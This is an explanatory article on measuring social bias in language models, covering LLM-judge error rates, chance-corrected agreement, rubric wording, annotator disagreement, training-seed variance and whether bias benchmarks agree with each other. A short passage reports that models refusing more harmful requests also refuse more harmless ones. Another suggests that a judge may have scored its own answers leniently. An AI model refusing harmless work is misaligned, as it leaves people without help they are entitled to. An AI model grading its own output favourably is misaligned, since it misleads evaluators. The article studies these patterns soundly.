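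When about a quarter of the words had typos, Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict from "neither" to one of the people 240 times, and from a person to "neither" only twice. GPT-5.4 was much steadier, with 30 changes one way and 24 the other. When the researchers combined several kinds of noise, the four judges together made 102 changes from "neither" to a person on questions about religion, but only 39 on questions about gender.

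Ryu and colleagues call these changes fabricated bias. They didn't check whether the person picked was the stereotyped one, so "unstable verdicts" would be a safer description. The result still matters to anyone who uses a judge to score messages from real users, because one group's messages may contain more misspellings than another's.

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recovers the true share:

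θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the letters, specificity is 0.95 for men and 0.88 for women, and the formula correctly gives 0 for both. But suppose the tester estimates a single specificity of 0.915 from a mixed sample of letters, and sensitivity is 0.80. The corrected shares are then −4.9% for men and 4.9% for women, which widens the false gap from 7 points to almost 10.

Fiedler found this problem when comparing two AI models instead of two groups. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. A correction that used the same error rates for both models reversed the direction of the difference, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. Correcting a bias gap therefore requires separate error rates for each group.

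### Agreement beyond chance

Testers estimate these error rates by comparing the judge's labels with people's. They often report only the percentage of answers on which the two agree, which can be high even when the judge is poor. Suppose two raters each read 100 letters and flag 10.

| | Second rater flags | Second rater passes |
|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 3 | 7 |
| First rater passes | 7 | 83 |

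They agree on 86 letters, but on only 3 of the 17 that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.86. If each rater flagged 10% of letters at random, the probability that both would flag a letter is 0.1 × 0.1 and the probability that both would pass it is 0.9 × 0.9, so the chance agreement pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If each rater had flagged half the letters and they had still agreed on 86%, kappa would be 0.72.

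In the example with the false 7-point gap, a careful person would flag nothing and agree with the judge on 91.5% of letters, but kappa would be 0. Kappa would also be 0 if the judge wrongly flagged 8.5% of each group's letters, which would produce no gap. A low kappa can indicate that a judge is poor, but it doesn't show whether the errors favour one group.

Raw agreement is still a common way to validate judges of bias. *FairI Tales* (2025), a benchmark of Indian stereotypes, reports that its judge agreed with people over 90% of the time. A reader can't tell how good that is without knowing how often each label occurred.

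Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether models gave equally helpful answers to requests from opposing political sides. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The accompanying notes, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, give kappas of 0.55 with GPT-5 and 0.76 with Opus 4.1. Most answers were even-handed, so chance agreement was high. If the kappa of 0.55 refers to the same labels as the 92%, chance agreement was about 0.82, as in the table above.

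It is reasonable to compare how often the model judges agree with each other and how often human raters do, instead of reading either figure alone. But the comparison shows only that the models were more consistent than people, not that they were more accurate, because two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

A judge can also be good at one label and poor at another. *BiasTrace* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 label how models reasoned about social groups. The judge's kappa with human annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.84 for labels such as making an assumption about a group, but only from 0.30 to 0.46 for two others, including whether the model acknowledged bias. The researchers dropped two further labels that fell below 0.3. A single kappa for the whole scheme would have hidden these differences.

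### Judges that are consistent and wrong

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. The judges compared answers for quality, not social bias, so their error rates may be different in bias tests.

On MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of answers, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, explains only part of this gap. The judge with the highest kappa had 84.9% raw agreement. If chance agreement were one-third, as they assume, its kappa would be 0.77, but they report 0.51. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called ties, so much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the judges handled ties.

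Two judges gave nearly the same verdicts each time but had a strong position effect, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the order. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and a position effect of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. An effect of 0.192 means that answers in one position won about 69% of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so each position should have won half the time. If a tester always showed such a judge the letter to a man first and asked which letter was warmer, position alone could produce a large gap between men and women, and the gap would reappear on every run.

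Judges of political slant and gender stereotypes can also agree with one another and still be wrong. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges whose kappas with one another were 0.84 to 0.91. They scored three prepared answers on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning. The left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. The judges could tell left from right, but despite their close agreement, they scored the balanced answer as left-leaning. They would therefore probably score a neutral model as left-leaning too.

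*From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) had two judges identify the main character in 100 stories, as part of a test for gender bias. The judges agreed with the majority of four human annotators only about 69% of the time. The standard deviation of that figure across four runs was 3 points or less, so a tester who checked only repeatability would have trusted the judges.

### Rewording the rubric

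Scoring the same answers twice is a weak check of a judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a pilot in which the judge gave 20 answers identical scores both times, for a reliability coefficient of 1.000. Zhu points out that the coefficient would be 1.000 however poor the judge was. For example, a judge that flagged every letter to a woman would also get 1.000.

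Internal consistency doesn't help detect a judge's errors either. In Zhu's main study, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 science answers against lists of ten points. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so the judge's errors had almost no effect on the coefficient. Simulations showed that it depended mainly on how much the answers differed.

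Repeated scoring can't detect errors that come from the rubric's wording, because the wording stays the same. The rubric in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) runs from 0 to 5 and gives a 1 for "acknowledging a stereotype or assumption without reinforcing it". An answer that mentions a stereotype to reject it may score as more biased than one that never mentions it. If models bring up stereotypes about women more often than stereotypes about men, even to reject them, that line of the rubric would produce a gap in bias scores between the two.

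Two judges can also apply the same rubric differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them said only that the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs down. The two judges' results differed most for Llama 4, so the choice of judge mattered more for some models than for others.

Zhu proposes scoring every answer under several wordings and using generalizability theory to estimate how much the wording contributes. Zhu tested this only in simulation, not on a real judge. In one scenario, the judge never changed its verdict under a given wording, but the coefficient averaged 0.865 instead of 1. With only three wordings, most single studies gave values from 0.67 to 0.99. Six to ten wordings, which Kishore recommends for grading, would be safer.

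It isn't obvious how much a judge's prompt can be reworded in a reliability check. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) test judges with typos, line breaks and synonyms in the prompt. They regard any more drastic change as creating a new measuring instrument that needs its own check. For a bias test, it seems better to ask, as with question formats, whether the rewording changes the definition. For example, a rubric that counts patronising praise as demeaning measures something different from one that doesn't.

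### When people disagree about what is biased

So far, people's labels have served as the truth, but people often disagree. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), human annotators who sorted political documents into left, centre and right agreed only 64% of the time. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that people struggled to give individual answers consistent bias scores, and that two people's scores differed about as much as a person's and the judge's. The judge may have been as good as a person, or the human labels may have been too noisy to show whether it was.

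If annotators disagree because of random error, averaging their scores reduces that error. A judge compared with the average can then look better than people. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), the judge agreed more closely with the average of three human scores than the annotators did with one another. The paper explains that averaging had smoothed out individual noise, so comparing the two levels of agreement is not fair.

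But averaging can also remove information. Suppose eight men and two women read a rejection letter, and both women find it patronising but none of the men do. The letter passes by majority vote. If the tester defined the bias as "letters that women would find demeaning", the two women's judgments are much better evidence than the majority's. If the tester defined it as "letters that say women are less capable", the answer should be clear from the text, and someone has probably misread it. So whether disagreement counts as error depends on how the tester defined the bias.

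Testers can also ask the same people to label the same letters again a few weeks later. Annotators who contradict their own earlier labels add error. If women and men each repeat their labels but still differ from each other, the difference is stable and worth reporting, with a separate score for each group. A stable difference isn't necessarily part of the construct, though. Supporters of two parties may consistently disagree about political slant because each prefers its own side. Agreement between opposing groups is therefore especially good evidence. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey in which Democrats and Republicans both rated xAI's models as having the second-strongest left-leaning slant.

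*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) examined whether models agree more with particular groups of annotators. Across three models and four datasets, the annotators' demographics mattered less than how much people disagreed about the text. The researchers conclude that models can label social science data without substantial representational harm. This is less reassuring for a bias test, because if people disagree most about texts that mention one group, the judge's errors will be concentrated there and may create a gap between groups.

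### Checks to run on a judge

The most important check is to have people label a sample of answers about each group. The tester can then calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each group. These labellers must not see the judge's verdicts first. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used labels from annotators who had seen an earlier judge's assessment, and warns that this inflates agreement with any judge that resembles the earlier one.

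The samples need to be fairly large. With 200 harmless letters per group, the difference between false-flag rates of 5% and 12% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the tester would probably notice it. With 50 per group, the standard error is 5.5 points, and the tester could easily miss a difference big enough to explain the whole 7-point gap. The tester can supplement the human labels with a cheaper test, changing only "Emily" to "James" in a finished letter and checking whether the judge's verdict changes.

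If the judge compares two answers, the tester should show it each pair in both orders. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Anand found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The tester should also report how often the order decided the outcome, as with the order of options in a test item.

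Next, the tester should score the same answers with several wordings of the rubric that keep the definition fixed, and report how much the gap changes. The tester can also use the human labels to find which lines of the rubric cause the judge's errors. In Zhu's study, 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

A second judge can expose errors that more answers would not average out. If a judge gives one hiring assistant higher scores because of its style, scoring 10,000 letters instead of 100 will not remove that bias. Anand calculated that when a single judge scores answers one at a time, reliability on MT-Bench could not exceed 0.798, however many questions the benchmark had.

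The second judge should come from a different family of models, and neither judge should be one of the models under test. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to score open-ended answers from seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini itself. They report that it gave stereotyped answers 100% of the time on a decision task scored by a text-matching program, but 57% of the time on sentence completion, where it scored its own answers. The average for all seven models on sentence completion was 82%. GPT-5.4-mini may stereotype less when it completes sentences, but it may also have scored its own answers leniently. A second judge would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

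Larger panels help less than their size suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that, on one benchmark, predictions of panel accuracy were off by about 8 points when they treated similar judges' errors as independent, and by less than 1 point when they allowed for shared errors. If every judge on a panel wrongly flags more letters to women, their vote will show the same false gap, and only a comparison with the human labels can reveal it.

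## Comparing models trained with different random seeds

If the supplier had trained the hiring assistant again with a different random seed, the gap might have been 7 or 13 points instead of 10. A firm judging the assistant it bought can ignore this variation, but it matters if the supplier says that its new training method reduces bias, because a small gap in one model might be luck.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) distinguishes the finished model, which it calls an artifact, from the recipe used to train it, which it calls a procedure. The effect of the training seed counts as error only in claims about the procedure. To reduce that error, the tester needs more models trained with different seeds, because repeating the test on one model with new sampling seeds doesn't change the model.

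### From word vectors to BERT

Researchers could study this early on with word vectors, which are cheap to train many times. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, used three collections of text and two training algorithms. For each combination they trained 32 sets of vectors that differed only in the seed, 192 sets in all. One of their scores for a word such as "poetry" is

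score = cos(poetry, father) − cos(poetry, mother)

where cos is larger the more closely two vectors point in the same direction. A positive score means that "poetry" lies closer to "father".

Du and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the seeds agree perfectly. It was above 0.6 for most words, though rare words more often had low agreement. The three scoring formulas they tried agreed with one another much less well, so for word vectors the choice of formula was a bigger problem than the seed. They also point out that downloading a published set of vectors doesn't remove the randomness, because those vectors still depend on the seed the publisher happened to use.

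Sellam and colleagues did the same for BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words. They repeated its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, 25 times. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They then trained five small programs on top of each BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested them on Winogender. The bias score was the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a program's tendency to link an occupation to one gender and that gender's share of the occupation's US workforce.

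Accuracy hardly varied between pretraining seeds (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that range could have come from the small programs, which had their own seeds. So Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each BERT and got 0.45 ± 0.11. When they averaged random sets of five scores, regardless of which BERT each came from, they got 0.45 ± 0.05. The two spreads would have been about equal if the pretraining seed had made no difference, so most of the variation came from pretraining.

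The seed can also matter in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model to a task. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) fine-tuned models to detect toxic text. One of them, DeBERTa-L, had a fairness gap for religion that ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 depending on the seed, while its accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. A developer who chose the most accurate run would have left its fairness more or less to chance.

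### Bias scores during training

A model's bias score may also depend on when its developer stops training. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, tested RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on sentences like "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions. For each profession, they divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". They repeated this on many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from the second half of pretraining, when the model had largely stopped getting better at predicting text. The ratios still varied, with a standard deviation between 21% and 95% of the mean, depending on the profession. Across five seeds of BERT, the scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.6.

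These figures probably overstate the problem for a whole benchmark. Each profession had only one sentence, and a ratio swings widely when its denominator is small. Averages over hundreds of items should be steadier.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, a November 2026 study of more than 780 checkpoints, suggests that models trained on the same text with different random seeds should end up with broadly similar biases, because the stereotypes its models picked up tended to be those whose words often occurred together in the training text. The study uses CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and scores bias as the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, after adjusting for length. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the CrowS-Pairs score rose most sharply in the first 7% or so of pretraining and then roughly levelled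 off.

Even so, single checkpoints are noisy. The gender score of another model, Pythia 1B, fell from 62.8% to 55.9% between two neighbouring checkpoints about a third of the way through training. That is a net change of 22 sentence pairs out of 320. Its overall score rose by 1.8 points between the last two checkpoints tested. A researcher who compared two training methods using one checkpoint from each could mistake a change of that size for an effect of the method.

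The study found little change in overall bias during post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) did find a change when checkpoints of OLMo 3 wrote stories about people with a given job and education. Each successive stage of post-training raised the odds that the model made the person a woman. The two results are compatible because choosing between prepared sentences and inventing a character are different tasks. But showing that a stage of post-training causes such a shift in general would require repeating that stage with several seeds.

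### Ten seeds of one model

The best public evidence on how training seeds affect bias in GPT-style models comes from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more versions of it with different seeds. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* tested all ten versions, including the original.

Overall scores varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. The lowest and highest CrowS-Pairs totals were 3.94 points apart, but scores for physical appearance, one of its categories, ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%, a spread of 19.44 points. Depending on the seed, the same training recipe appeared to produce a model that leaned slightly against stereotypes about appearance or one that clearly favoured them. The study concludes that total scores can hide larger differences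 within individual types of bias.

That is true, but the category has only 72 items, so 19.44 points is 14 items. Scores on short tests also vary more by chance. The last column of the table shows the range we would expect if each of the ten models had decided every item by tossing a coin weighted to match the category's average score.

| CrowS-Pairs category | Items | Observed range (points) | Observed range (items) | Range from coin tosses (points) |
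|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 72 | 19.4 | 14 | 18 |
| Disability | 65 | 12.3 | 8 | 17 |
| Age | 91 | 11.0 | 10 | 16 |
| Gender | 320 | 4.4 | 14 | 8 |
| Race | 508 | 6.7 | 34 | 7 |
| All items | 1,677 | 3.9 | 66 | 4 |

The range for physical appearance is about what coin tosses would give. It is also about five times the range for the whole benchmark, which is what the difference in length alone would predict. Gender moved by the same number of items, 14, but looks far steadier because it has 320 of them. (A leftover category with only 11 items had a range of 27 points, which is three items.)

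The 14-item difference between the two models is still real, because sentence-pair tests involve no sampling. But 72 items can't establish that one model is more prejudiced about appearance in general, since another 72 might rank the models differently. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues similarly suspect that the large variation in bias scores across seeds reflects short benchmarks and poor items more than real differences in bias. One way to test this is to split each category's items in half and check whether the seeds that score high on one half also score high on the other.

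The random seed can affect a model's measured bias. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 pronoun-resolution models on each of two BERT models trained with different seeds. The average bias correlations were 0.37 and 0.57, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). However, they had already noticed that one of the two BERT models looked unusual, so the p-value is somewhat too small.

### The seed that looks most neutral

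*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* concludes that training several models with different seeds and releasing the one with the best bias score is unlikely to be a reliable way to reduce bias. Among the ten Pythia models, seed 3 came closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs, at 50.1%, but seed 4 came closest on StereoSet, at 56.6%.

Another reason to distrust seeds 3 and 4 is that *PolyPythias* identifies them as the only outliers among its 410M runs. Both had spikes in their training error and ended up worse at ordinary language tasks, so their scores may look neutral partly because the models learned less. Without these two seeds, the standard deviation across seeds falls from 1.21 to about 0.73 on CrowS-Pairs and from 0.84 to about 0.58 on StereoSet.

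The two abnormal runs also account for the apparent agreement between the benchmarks. The two sets of scores correlate at about 0.47 across all ten models and about −0.57 across the eight normal runs. With so few models, either correlation could be due to chance, but there is no sign that a low score on one benchmark predicts a low score on the other.

A score of 50% isn't necessarily neutral either. Before any training, when its weights were random, Pythia 1B gave the stereotyped sentence a higher score in 58% of the gender pairs and 22% of the pairs about sexual orientation. These results can't reflect stereotypes, because the model had not been trained on any text. They probably come from the length adjustment. An untrained model gives all tokens about the same probability, so dividing by length favours the sentence with more letters per token, and "straight" has more letters than "gay".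 Testers can check for this by scoring an untrained copy of the model, if the developer has released one.

### How large a debiasing gain has to be

Suppose a developer trains one model in the usual way and another with a debiasing method, and the second has a stereotype score 2 points lower. Assume that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as they did for the ten Pythia models on CrowS-Pairs. With n separately trained models in each arm of the comparison, the standard error of the difference is

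standard error = 1.2 × √(2/n)

| Models per arm | Standard error | 95% interval for the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 points | −1.3 to 5.3 points |
| 5 | 0.76 points | 0.2 to 3.8 points |

With one model per arm, a difference of at least 2 points in either direction would appear about 24% of the time even if the method did nothing. The developer would also have to take the figure of 1.2 from someone else's models, because a single model has no spread to measure. With five models per arm, the developer can estimate the spread, and the interval just excludes zero. The interval is slightly wider than 1.96 standard errors each way because the spread is estimated from ten models. If the true improvement were 2 points, an experiment of this size would miss it about a third of the time. Seven models per arm would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting it.

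A method that modifies a finished model takes fewer training runs to test, because the developer can measure each model before and after, which cancels out much of the seed's effect. If the scores before and after correlate at 0.8 across seeds, the standard error for a single before-and-after pair is 1.2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.76 points, the same as for five separately trained models per arm. The developer still needs several pairs to estimate the correlation.

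Sellam and colleagues used such pairs to test a method that randomly swaps "he" and "she" in the training text. They gave each of their 25 BERTs some extra training on the swapped text, and the average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). But individual models' scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. A team that compared one ordinary BERT with one treated BERT from a different seed could easily have concluded that the method made bias worse.

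They then trained 25 new BERTs from scratch on the swapped text. The average was lower again, 0.19 against 0.26 for the models with extra training. To test whether this difference was due to chance, they repeatedly drew random samples of both the seeds and the 60 occupations and recalculated it each time. The p-value was 0.132. It was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations. Resampling only the seeds would have made the improvement look clear, because it ignores the fact that the occupations are also a sample. The intervals in the table above also leave out the error from sampling occupations, so they apply only to the items in the test.

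Other studies show that variation between seeds can often obscure an effect. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes a re-examination of debiasing methods for clinical text, in which the improvements were not statistically significant after the researchers accounted for randomness in training. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), researchers trained a speech model with six seeds at each of several compression levels. Seeds caused more variation in fairness than compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, the spread across seeds was 2.7 times as wide as the confidence interval from a single run.

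Detecting a large effect takes fewer models. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on two different datasets and measured how far its internal representations of social groups shifted. Three seeds were plenty to distinguish the two datasets, because their results differed by 0.38 while the standard deviations across seeds were 0.013 and 0.024.

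The same arithmetic applies to claims about training data. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* also compares 25 models with about a billion parameters, each trained on a different mix of text, with one seed per mix. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1.77 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.14 on StereoSet. If seeds matter as much for these models as for Pythia 410M, they could explain about half the variance. The study reports that removing FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, lowered the CrowS-Pairs total, but the drop was only 0.9 points, which a new seed could easily produce. A rise of 3.7 points after filtering one of the text collections for quality is harder to attribute to the seed, although it is one of the largest differences among many comparisons.

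### Models that outsiders can't retrain

Few people can do these experiments on the models that firms use. *PolyPythias* stops at 410 million parameters because of the cost of computing. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters and different seeds, but *PolyPythias* notes that these had not been released. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) lists two more public families of models with several seeds, DataDecide and Delphi. Only the developers of the largest commercial models could retrain them with another seed, and they have little reason to do so given the cost.

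It is unclear whether seeds matter less in larger models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models differing only in their seed disagree less about the next token as they grow, but only by about 27% to 37% for each tenfold increase in size. They did not measure bias, which could behave differently.

Outsiders can download an open model and fine-tune it with several seeds, which is much cheaper than pretraining several models. This is a fair test of a debiasing method applied to that model during fine-tuning. It doesn't show how the method would work on models with different pretraining seeds, and it will probably understate the variation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models are more alike when they share more of their training before splitting off.

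A tester can show that the new version of a commercial model has a smaller bias gap than the old one, but not that the company's new training method caused the difference. If the company claims it did, the tester can ask how many models it trained with each method.

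## Testing whether the score reflects biased behaviour

Suppose a team has tested the hiring assistant on enough applications, repeated the runs, varied the wording and checked the judge, and the gap is 10 points every time. That figure could still be a poor predictor of whom the assistant recommends at work. To find out, the team needs to compare the test with other tests of the same bias (convergent validity), with measures of other things (discriminant validity) and with behaviour in realistic tasks (ecological validity).

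Researchers have doubted for years that bias scores agree with behaviour. Morehouse and colleagues cite *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, a 2021 paper led by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, as evidence that tests of a model's word vectors fail to predict bias in the tasks that use those vectors. In *Beyond Trick Tests and Toward RUTEd Evaluation* (2024), Lum and colleagues called for a move from trick tests to evaluations based on realistic use and tangible effects (RUTEd).

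In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) applied eight criteria from the social sciences to their own measures of bias in text and word vectors.

| Criterion | What a measure has to do | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Pass a basic sanity check | "Nurse" should lean female and "carpenter" male |
| Content validity | Match the definition of the construct | Compared the formula with their definition of bias |
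| Convergent validity | Agree with credible measures of the same construct | Compared automatic word counts with human judgements |
| Predictive validity | Predict related outcomes | Compared scores for 104 occupations with US workforce data |
| Hypothesis validity | Help to answer scientific questions | Tested whether debiasing methods work |
| Consequential validity | Do good when people use it | Left mostly to the future |
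| Agreement between annotators | Give similar results with different annotators | Had five researchers label 40 passages |
| Sensitivity | Stay stable when settings change | Shortened the word lists and swapped formulas |

They could not apply the convergent criterion directly, because they found no earlier measure credible enough to compare theirs with. Instead they compared two versions of their own measure, one using human judgements and one using word counts.

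The predictive check exposed a fault in an older measure that repeated runs would have missed. The measure's scores were negatively correlated with changes in the US workforce over the twentieth century (−0.65 for gender and −0.90 for race). Bommasani and Liang think this is probably because the formula adds a word's associations with men and women when it should take the difference. However, the check compared the scores with employment in the United States, not with a model's behaviour.

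### Do tests of the same bias agree?

In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models with three tests of gender and nationality bias. They measured accuracy on BBQ, had a judge rate answers to loaded questions such as why women tend to be too dramatic (about 350 questions for each kind of bias), and compared the tone of texts about different groups. On nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on tone. On gender, Flan-T5-XL came first with the judge and last on tone.

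Some of the answers suggest why. In one BBQ item, the model reads about a British friend who was rude to everyone at a party and is then asked who is a rude guest. Llama replied that the question could not be answered, so it lost the point. Asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan answered "They are competitive" and passed with 7 out of 10. Llama gave a longer answer about historical, social and cultural factors, scored 5 and failed.

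The study shows that the choice of test can change which model a buyer picks. It can't show how well such tests agree in general, because with five models only a perfect match between two rankings would be statistically significant. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the models tested.

Part of the disagreement between tests may come from their items. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, took the gender items from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, removed or repaired the faulty ones, and rewrote the rest so that the two sentences in a pair differed only in gender. They then scored about 20 versions of four older models, including BERT. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks rose from 0.33 to 0.45.

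Next they sorted the 410 remaining items by the component of gender stereotyping each one tested. Items about roles and behaviours, such as who should wash the dishes, made up 54% of CrowS-Pairs but only 22% of StereoSet. When they weighted the items so that each component counted equally, the correlation rose to 0.67. They also compared the benchmarks on one component at a time.

| Component | Correlation between the two benchmarks |
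|---|---|
| Personality traits | 0.79 |
| Physical characteristics | 0.51 |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 0.48 |
| Roles and behaviours | 0.30 |

These figures are rough. A correlation of 0.67 across 20 independent models would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.32 to 0.86, and these models weren't all independent, since most were debiased copies of the same four models. Still, the increase fits the idea that the benchmarks disagreed partly because they covered different mixtures of stereotypes.

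In a much larger comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety topics such as bias and refusal. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models scored too much alike and four with formatting problems, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Rankings were consistently similar across benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning, but correlations between bias benchmarks varied widely and were often close to zero or negative.

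### Scores that follow something other than bias

A bias score can also correlate too strongly with a measure of something other than bias. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average difference in correlation was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the question is who is strong. The text doesn't contain the answer. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ has a separate bias score that accounts for the direction of the errors, but developers announcing new commercial models often report accuracy on BBQ as their only bias result.

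In another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model uses details such as race, gender, age and education to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The bias score is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts a high income. This score correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge of real inequality may produce bigger differences between groups. Whether that counts as bias depends on the standard the tester chose, as with the two developers who wanted different links between genders and jobs.

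Refusals can distort scores too. In the same study, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a test that counts every refusal as fair will partly measure caution. Berrayana and colleagues point out that a model that gave the same reply to every prompt would look perfectly unbiased on their test of tone, even though it would be useless. Answer length may also distort scores, since a longer answer gives a judge more to object to.

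A tester can check for these problems by correlating the bias score with each model's general ability, refusal rate and average answer length. Suppose two bias tests correlate at 0.6 across many models, and each correlates at 0.7 with a measure of ability. The partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains among models of equal ability:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₐr₂ₐ) / √((1 − r₁ₐ²)(1 − r₂ₐ²))

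Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁ₐ and r₂ₐ are their correlations with ability. The result is 0.11/0.51, or about 0.22, so most of the apparent agreement about bias would come from ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for ability in this way.

### Comparing questionnaires with behaviour

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compares versions of a test with each other, different tests with each other, and tests with behaviour. The researchers gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory asks how much the model agrees with 22 statements, such as "Women are too easily offended". The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight questions about Black people's place in society, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 about values such as fairness and respect for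 authority. Each model answered each item separately, at its default temperature, with five sampling seeds.

To measure reliability, the researchers changed the questionnaires in three ways and counted how many answers stayed the same. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the 17 models.

| Change | Sexism questionnaire | Racism questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded the items | 0.41–0.74 | 0.33–0.88 |
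| Reversed the order of the answer options | 0.19–0.91 | 0.00–0.90 |
| Changed "Your answer:" to "Your answer?" | 0.80–1.00 | 0.64–1.00 |

Most models were as consistent after rewording as people were. Their figures look low, but they fell within the range of the 144 people who answered both versions. Reversing the answer options reduced consistency more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire after the reversal. On the racism questionnaire, Gemma 3 1B kept all its answers after the punctuation change and none after the reversal, as it would if it were choosing by position.

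The questionnaires correlated with one another as psychological theory predicts. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (0.47). Models that put more weight on authority scored higher on benevolent sexism (0.43), the view of women as pure and in need of men's protection. Models that put more weight on fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37).

The researchers then compared the scores with behaviour. They left out one model, Centaur, because it did not follow the instructions well enough.

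In the test for sexism, each model wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with matching ages and occupations. A program counted words from five lists, including "communal" words such as "warm", which are stereotypically female, and "agentic" words such as "confident", which are stereotypically male. For each list, it divided the odds of a listed word appearing in letters for the gender stereotypically associated with those words by the odds for the other gender. A model's score was the average of the five ratios, so 1 means no difference. The models scored between 1.42 and 1.75.

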